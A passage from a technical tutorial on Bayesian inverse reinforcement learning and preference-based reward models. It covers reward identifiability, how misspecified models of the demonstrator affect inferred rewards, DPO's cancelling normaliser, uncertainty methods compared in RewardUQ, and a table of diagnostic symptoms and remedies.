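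A practical response is to report quantities that the demonstrations do determine, such as the sum of the two tolls or the difference in total reward between two policies. Skalse and Abate also use a distance between reward functions that is zero exactly when the two rank all policies in the same order. It replaces each reward with the smallest version that differs only by potential shaping or S′-redistribution, rescales that version to length 1, and takes half the ordinary distance between the results. An analyst could apply it to pairs of posterior draws to see how much of the uncertainty affects decisions.

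Some of these differences start to matter when the environment changes. If engineers repair the crossing so that the barrier is up 90% of the time, the version that gives 10 or 0 averages 9, while the other still averages 5. The original demonstrations cannot show which version is right, but demonstrations at a crossing with different odds could.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The other problem is that people do not choose according to the maximum-entropy model. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared reward inference using the correct model of a simulated demonstrator's irrationality with inference that assumed ordinary noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted demonstrator went to a nearby reward because a better one was too far away to notice. Under the standard model, this choice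 implied that the nearby reward was almost as good.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in the model of the demonstrator can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is almost identical to the model's in every state, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. They consider this case unlikely in practice because the behaviour differs only in tiny intervals around the exact actions in the data.

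Their positive result is a bound. If θ* is the true parameter and θ̃ is the one that fits best under the assumed model, then

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour) ]

where the average on the right is over the states that the demonstrator visits. The constant c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as θ changes. It has to be positive everywhere, a condition called strong log-concavity. For the trajectory model with a linear reward, c is zero whenever some direction is flat, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

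In Hong and colleagues' experiments with grids and Lunar Lander, small errors in the model of a short-sighted, overconfident or inexperienced demonstrator caused only small errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a policy to imitate 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. As they moved the assumed model towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. These results are encouraging but limited, because each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and so could not have the flat directions that cause trouble with richer rewards.

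Skalse and Abate reply that a unique best-fitting reward, which Hong and colleagues assume, rarely exists in practice. They also object to measuring errors by squared distance, because a reward is far from its double even though both rank policies identically. Squared distance also treats a tiny reward and its negative as close, although they rank policies in opposite orders. Using their own distance measure, they prove that the standard models cannot guarantee an accurate reward if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong, however slightly.

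Suppose, for example, that a reward gives 900 for entering a certain room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two amounts cancel, so an analyst who assumes 0.9 cannot detect them. A demonstrator whose real discount factor is 0.95 values the visit at 900 − 950 = −50 and avoids the room. The analyst will explain this with some other reward that makes the room unattractive. If the real factor is 0.901, the visit is worth −1, but making both amounts 50 times larger makes it −50 again.

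The disagreement therefore depends largely on which rewards are plausible. The negative theorems allow rewards with enormous hidden components that cancel under the analyst's assumptions. Using a prior that makes such rewards improbable, or assuming the reward is linear in a few features, can rule them out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their results, but the restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

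Errors in β are less dangerous. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analysed which errors the standard models tolerate. Skalse and Abate restate its finding that a wrong β still leads to a reward that ranks policies correctly. The finding assumes an unrestricted reward and unlimited data. A wrong β still changes the location and width of a posterior, as the table above shows.

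More data of the same kind can't show which model of the demonstrator is right. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both the reward and the demonstrator model from one dataset. Simulation-based calibration cannot help either, because it simulates demonstrators from the assumed model.

An analyst can check the fitted posterior by simulating demonstrations from it and comparing them with the real ones, which is called posterior predictive checking. The comparison must use something that the fit did not already match. Maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward chooses weights that make the average features agree, so similar averages are not evidence for the model. With three routes and two weights, the fit can reproduce all three route frequencies, so comparing those frequencies would not test the model either.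 Better checks compare the variation between trips, whether the same person repeats the same mistake, and behaviour on a different map.

### Reward models that learn from comparisons

Developers of language models face a simpler version of the normalising problem. When a reward model learns from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry constant has only two terms, and the probability that a person prefers response y to y′ is

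exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

Any number added to both rewards in a comparison cancels. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this. It writes the reward of a response y as λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z, where π is the trained model, π₀ is the original model, and Z is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Z is the same for both responses, so the λ log Z term cancels.

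The cancellation creates a flat direction. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for these reward models, warns that it can distort uncertainty estimates based on the spread of an ensemble. Suppose one network gives two responses rewards of 5 and 4, and another gives them −5 and −6. Both networks predict a 73% preference for the first response, but the standard deviation of each response's reward across the networks is about 7. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty during training that keeps rewards centred around zero. Measuring the spread of the difference between the two rewards would also avoid the problem.

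The study compared four methods: an ensemble of small networks on top of a language model, an ensemble of lightly modified copies of the whole model, dropout in a model trained by direct preference optimisation, and a linear reward with a Laplace approximation to its posterior. It used models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three training datasets. The linear reward did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one dataset. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model fixed gained most from starting with a model already trained to judge responses.

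In *RewardUQ*, predicted preferences were usually within 10 percentage points of the observed frequencies, and the error of the upper and lower bounds was typically below 4 points. The bound error counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so bounds of 0 and 1 on every preference would have zero error. *RewardUQ* partly compensates with a separate score that rewards confident correct predictions. Both measures concern preferences between responses, so they do not show whether a posterior over reward parameters has the right width.

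### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The table covers the main failures from this and earlier sections.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The posterior favours rewards that rate every trajectory highly | The likelihood omits Z(θ) | Add a constant to one candidate's reward; the posterior should not move | Include log Z(θ) |
| The posterior favours rewards whose best trajectories are rare in the sample | Sampling underestimates log Z(θ) | Plan for those rewards and compare the best trajectory with the estimate | Sample from policies trained for several values of θ |
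| The variational objective exceeds the log evidence | A policy gives a lower bound on log Z(θ) | Train the policy further at the fitted θ and see whether the bound rises | Use an upper bound or a better policy |
| Duplicating the demonstrations does not narrow the posterior | One policy for all θ, or a single Q-function as in AVRIL | Compare widths with an exact posterior at several values of K | Condition the policy on θ, or model uncertainty in the Q-values |
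| Repeated, varied choices leave the posterior wide | The objective averages the likelihood separately for each action, as in QVIRL | Fit many repeated choices in a task with one state | Average the log-likelihood over draws of the Q-values |
| An exchange sampler stays unsure despite many consistent demonstrations | It counts one simulated trajectory K times | Simulate K separate trajectories | Keep the K simulations |
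| Double Metropolis–Hastings stays close to the prior | The inner chain is too short | Lengthen it until the posterior stops changing | Use the longer chain |
| With no demonstrations, a sampler over Q-values does not return the prior | The density omits the determinant | Add the determinant and run it again | Keep the determinant |
| Inferred rewards make sensible but risky options look worse than they are | The trajectory model treats luck as choice | Refit with maximum causal entropy | Keep the causal model |
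| A longer time limit greatly increases Z(θ) | The infinite sum diverges | Keep doubling the limit | Give that θ zero likelihood |
| Adding near-identical trajectories changes the posterior | The model counts them as separate options | Merge them and fit again | Weight trajectories by similarity |
| Different starting points give different posteriors | A single Gaussian covers one of several peaks | Run MCMC from each starting point | Use a mixture or a normalising flow |
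| Intervals are narrow for weights that always change together | The approximation treats the weights as independent | Compare with a fit that allows correlations | Use a full covariance matrix |
| A network does well on simulations but gives odd results for one person | The person is unlike the simulated demonstrators | Fit that person's data separately | Refine the fit or broaden the simulations |
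| A weight's posterior follows the prior | The demonstrations do not identify the weight | Change the prior and fit again | Report identified combinations, or get demonstrations elsewhere |
| Calibration is good, but simulated behaviour looks unlike real behaviour | The model of the demonstrator is wrong | Compare features of behaviour that the fit did not match | Change the model, and report results under several |
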